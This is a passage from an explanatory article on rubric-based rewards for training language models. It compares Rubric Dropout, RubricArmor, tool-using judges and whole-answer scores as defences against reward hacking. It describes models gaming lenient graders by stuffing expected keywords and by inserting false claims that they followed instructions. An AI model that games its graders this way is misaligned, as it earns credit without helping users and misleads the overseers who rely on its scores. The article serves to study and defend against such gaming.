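The first two rewrites remove most of the stuffed answer's points but leave it tied with the useful hospital advice. The third puts the hospital advice ahead. None of the rewrites helps with the lenient grader, which gave the stuffed answer full marks even though the items in the original case were already claims.

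Rewriting also takes work because someone has to know the right answer to each case. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that this is hard to do across a whole dataset, so generic items end up in training. They reproduce a rubric from RubricHub about nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. One item requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" when explaining why young children are prone to the injury. Another directly rewards keywords by requiring two names for the injury to appear at least twice each.

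A model can write the claims instead, but rewarding it for helping a judge pick the better answer can push it back toward generic items. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* trained a small model to write rubrics from the user's instruction alone, then rewarded it whenever its rubric led a judge to prefer the better of two answers. The extra training raised the judge's average accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1%. But on chat prompts, the rubrics' agreement with expert-written ones fell from an F1 of 32.1 to 27.0. The share of items containing "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%, and the model dropped some explicit requirements, such as writing the whole answer in Spanish.

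### Grading how well an answer meets an item

The judge in the same paper marks some items, called hard rules, as met or failed, and scores others, called principles, from 0 to 100. Its instruction to distinguish superficial mention from stronger treatment applies only to principles about coverage. A score of 20 means minimal evidence and 80 means strong fulfilment. Even if nobody rewrites the item about drug interactions, the stuffed answer might get 20 for covering them and the honest answer 90.

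The researchers didn't test this instruction on its own, and their results for principles in general are modest. The principles only break ties between answers that meet the same number of hard rules. About two-fifths of the benchmark pairs tied on hard rules, and in those pairs the principle scores favoured the better answer 58% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These were ordinary answers rather than stuffed ones, but scores that separate good answers from bad this weakly are not much of a defence by themselves.

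Partial credit can raise a stuffed answer's score, so a grade for superficial mention has to be worth close to nothing. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a judge answers "yes", "part" or "no" for each item, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. On the original warfarin rubric, the strict yes-or-no grader gave the stuffed answer 2/15, or 0.13. If the grader had answered "part" for the three items it rejected, the score would have been 8.5/15, or 0.57.

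The judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* can also run short programs to count words or check a format, which helps when an answer contains false claims about itself. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different judges and tested them on IFEval, a set of 541 instructions that a program can check. One copy got its rewards from Rubric-ARM, a judge that reads answers without running programs. After training, 56 of its answers included an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, up from 1 before. The share of prompts on which it met every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. With the tool-using judge, at most 2 answers included such a claim, and the share of prompts with every instruction met rose to 76.0%.

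A sentence certifying the answer's own compliance is close to keyword stuffing, because it earns credit without adding content. But the tool may not be what prevented such sentences. Rubric-RM, another judge that only reads, also led to just 1 such claim on IFEval. It did worse on a second benchmark, where 47 of 1,200 answers contained a compliance statement, compared with 14 before training and 20 to 25 with the tool. Programs also can't check whether an answer tells the daughter what to do.

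### Adding a score for the whole answer

Weng and colleagues put less weight on the rubric by adding two other scores. GPT-5 writes the rubric from the prompt before training starts, with a preference for items that a superficial answer can't satisfy. A judge scores the answer against the rubric ($s_r$) and separately rates the whole answer without it ($s_g$). Where the prompt sets explicit limits, such as a word count, programs check them ($s_c$). With all three scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

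$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

or $(s_r + \alpha s_g)/(1+\alpha)$ if there is nothing for a program to check.

The whole-answer score helps against keyword stuffing because it doesn't depend on a list of expected points, but averaging it with the rubric score weakens it. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, and the stuffed answer gets 1.0 from the lenient rubric grader and 0.1 from the whole-answer judge, for a reward of 0.55. The hospital advice gets 0.4 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.50. The stuffed answer still gets the higher reward, which it wouldn't under a cap.

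Weng and colleagues also reduce $\alpha$ steadily during training, because they reason that a general impression is most useful early on and specific requirements matter more as answers improve. This seems backwards for keyword stuffing, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that as training went on, a larger share of the new credit given by a weak grader was unearned. Weng and colleagues did not compare other schedules.

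On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a scorer can pick out the best answer, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the whole-answer score alone 80.0, and the two together 84.7. Adding the programs raised the result to 85.1. The gains over the rubric alone were smaller when Weng and colleagues used these rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's average over three benchmarks was 40.3 before training and 47.2 after training with the rubric alone. It reached 47.8 with the whole-answer score added, and 49.9 with the programs as well.

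### Penalties, and why faults are hard to list

A rubric can also deduct points for empty phrases. Suppose an evaluator adds a negative item, "Names a topic without saying anything about it", to the mention-only warfarin rubric. The stuffed answer has 15 points and the hospital advice has 6, so the penalty must be more than 9 points to rank the hospital advice first.

Some training methods include negative criteria as standard. According to Yang, Guo and colleagues, RIFL, the method in *AdvancedIF* (2026), adds a fixed set of them to penalise known failures. They object that somebody has to write these criteria.

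Knowing what to penalise is harder because, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out, nobody can list every way an answer might go wrong. For example, few people would think to penalise an answer for praising its own compliance until they had seen a model do it.

A rubric item that checks for a fault can also reward an answer for doing nothing. In an example from *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, a user asks for a college recommendation that contains the letter p at least 15 times. The rubric requires coherent writing rather than characters "inserted only to satisfy the letter count". It also requires any claims about the recommended college to be accurate. Neither of the two answers recommended a college, so both met the accuracy item. The answer with enough p's passed three of the four hard rules without answering the question.

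To catch new faults, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares the model's current answers with reference answers during training and adds criteria based on the comparison. In *Rubric Armor* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues object that such methods respond only to behaviour the model has already shown. This is a real limitation, but it also means the new criteria address faults that actually occur. Fan and Yoon's model also benefited from a rubric that changed during training.

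### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues leave the rubric as it is and change which items count. They argue that a fixed rubric is an easy target, because a shortcut that satisfies an item earns the same reward at every step. Rubric Dropout removes a random part of the rubric each time:

1. For each prompt, the training program sets aside a random fraction $f$ of the criteria, always keeping at least three.
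2. The judge grades all 16 of the model's answers to the prompt on the full rubric, as usual.
3. The program calculates every answer's reward from the kept criteria only.
4. After the update, it draws a new subset for the next step.

With $m_k = 1$ if criterion $k$ is kept and 0 if not, the reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight and $s_k$ the judge's verdict. The judge does no extra work, and evaluation still uses the whole rubric.

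All answers to one prompt must be graded on the same subset of items because GRPO compares them with one another. Suppose the strict grader used three of the original warfarin rubric's four positive items, drawn separately for each answer. The stuffed answer would score 2/10, or 0.20, if its subset left out the item about the two drugs. "Take him to hospital tonight" would score 2/11, or 0.18, if its subset left out the item about urgent care. Training would then favour the stuffed answer because of the draw. With a shared subset of three items, the hospital advice always scores at least as high as the stuffed answer.

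Dropout does not lower the average reward for a shortcut relative to anything else. Let $u$ be an answer's lead over the group average in weighted points, and $\delta_k$ the difference between its verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict. If the program drops each criterion independently, then before GRPO's usual scaling

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\,u_{\text{full}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

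Suppose one answer leads by 6 points on a single item and another leads by 2 points on each of three items. At $f = 0.5$, both lead by 3 points on average, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and 1.7 for the second. An advantage that depends on one item is therefore a noisier signal than one spread across several items. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

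Grading on a subset of the items protects less well against keyword stuffing. With the lenient grader, the stuffed warfarin answer meets every positive item, so it gets full marks on any subset. Its lead is spread over several items, as a real improvement's would be. In the earlier example, where one of eight poor answers gained 2 points from a stock phrase, that answer has the same advantage of about 2.5 whenever the program keeps the item, and none when it drops it. At $f = 0.5$, the phrase would still spread, at roughly half the speed.

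### What dropout achieved

Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models on outside benchmarks, using HealthBench Hard for medicine and 368 unseen prompts from ResearchQA for science. The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

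| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | About 30% | About 50% | Science, no dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The researchers recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. In a test of a wider range with the largest model on medicine, dropping 20% raised the score by 0.6 points compared with dropping none, and dropping 40% raised it by 0.4. Dropping 60% lowered it by 0.5, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what a good answer needs.

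Dropout helps by slowing the decline after the peak, not by raising the peak, so it is most useful when you can't tell when to stop training. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than the average late checkpoint with dropout. The gap is much larger in science, where the ordinary run peaked at 67.5 and the late checkpoints with dropout averaged 57.4.

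Dropping half the criteria also left much of the unearned credit in place. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini gave the same model credit that the stronger judge refused on 40.4% of all criteria before the change and 37.2% after it. In science, the share fell from 37.3% to 29.5%.

The smaller gains may be due to chance. The researchers repeated only one dropout setting, the 4-billion-parameter model on medicine at about 50% dropout. The first run scored 26.2, as in the table, and the second scored 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. The science gains at the largest size are more convincing, because both dropout settings produced them and they are twice as large as the 3.1-point gap between the repeated runs.

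Some details suggest that dropout reduced reliance on templates. Late in training without it, the model's answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. With half the criteria dropped, the largest model met 44.0% of the HealthBench items on awareness of context, up from 31.3%, but its communication score hardly changed. The 4-billion-parameter model gained only half a point on context.

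A variant called Block Dropout groups similar items and drops them together. If two items reward the same phrase, ordinary dropout at 50%, which drops each item independently, removes both a quarter of the time, while Block Dropout removes both half the time. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons. But for the 2.8-point gap, the researchers used the later run of each method, and in the earlier pair of runs ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

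### RubricArmor

Yang, Zhang and colleagues try to find a rubric's weaknesses before training, by attacking it. Their system, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should pass every item but seriously fail the user, and describes the failure.
2. The grader scores the answer. If it passes every item, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the failure is real and serious.
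3. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the failure.
4. The grader scores the same answer again. The system keeps the change only if the answer now fails at least one item and a reviewer agrees that the new rubric is fair.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

The stuffed answer would be a successful attack on the mention-only warfarin rubric, and the repair would probably be one of the rewrites above. But an attack counts only if it gets full marks, so a repair only has to make it fail one item. RubricArmor weights items equally, so after one repair the stuffed answer could still score 3/4 on the four positive items and no longer count as an attack, even though three items would still give credit for a mention. To get full marks again, the attacker would have to add the missing advice and stuff the rest,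 and the quality judge might not call that a serious failure.

In the main test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote and repaired the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini used them to grade pairs of answers. Averaged over nine test sets, GPT-4.1-mini picked the better answer 70.1% of the time with the unrepaired rubrics and 77.1% with the repaired ones. The best competing method reached 74.0%. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.36 to 4.66 items on one benchmark, so the gain came from better items rather than more of them.

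The repaired rubrics also raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, from 63.4% to 71.5% on that benchmark. This suggests that precise wording can partly compensate for a weak grader.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 user questions. Training with repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks. On HealthBench Hard, which was not used in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 28.9 before training, 29.6 after training with unrepaired rubrics, and 32.2 after training with repaired ones. The researchers call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. Accuracy at picking the better answer is also indirect evidence, since *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* found that it can rise while rubrics move away from what experts would ask for.

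### Which methods faced inserted phrases

None of these studies planted expected phrases in poor answers and measured the score before and after its change.

| Change | Extra cost | What the test used |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting items as claims | Knowledge of each case | The worked example above |
| Tool-using judge | Short programs during grading | Ordinary answers, plus a count of self-certifying ones |
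| Whole-answer score | A second judgement of each answer | Ordinary answers |
| Rubric Dropout | Almost none | A stronger judge's scores on outside benchmarks |
| RubricArmor | Up to seven rounds per rubric, once | Ordinary answer pairs and outside benchmarks |

RubricArmor's design comes closest to testing for stuffing, because its attacker can write stuffed answers, but the paper doesn't report how many of its attacks did this. For methods that change the rubric or the judge, an evaluator could easily test for stuffing by scoring a fixed set of stuffed and honest answers with the old and new versions. For Rubric Dropout, the evaluator would need to count stock phrases in the trained model's answers.

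### The cost of strictness

A stricter rubric can also reject good answers. The item that requires "ligament laxity" would fail an answer that makes the same point by saying a small child's ligaments are still loose. Deng and colleagues' grader had a similar problem with synonyms.

A rubric that requires a precise claim can require the wrong one. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* describes a user who asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year". Rubric-ARM's rubric required the answer to multiply an annual amount by the number of years, although the user hadn't said the amount was annual. The expert preferred an answer that asked for the interest rate, but Rubric-ARM's judge chose one that assumed a rate of 3% and miscalculated the result by about $46,000.

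RubricArmor tested a variant in which the attacker only described possible faults, without writing an answer that had them, and the repair model changed the rubric accordingly. On a set of difficult chat questions, this variant's accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 74.7% for the unrepaired rubrics and 78.7% for the full process, which confirms each fault before repairing the rubric. The researchers suspect that repairs for imagined faults penalised valid answers.

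Writing each rubric item as a claim, without prescribing the words, avoids part of the problem. Limiting each item to one claim also helps, because an answer that explains the danger but omits the advice to stop the ibuprofen should lose only the points for that advice. Before using a rewritten rubric, an evaluator can test it on several good answers that word the same advice differently.

A grader such as GPT-4o-mini could, it seems, be stricter. Yang, Guo and colleagues compared its verdicts with the stronger judge's on answers from the 8-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on 41.5% of medical criteria and wrongly withheld it on 2.5%. But that model had spent 600 steps learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts. Someone without that practice who gives the right advice in their own words would probably be denied credit more often.
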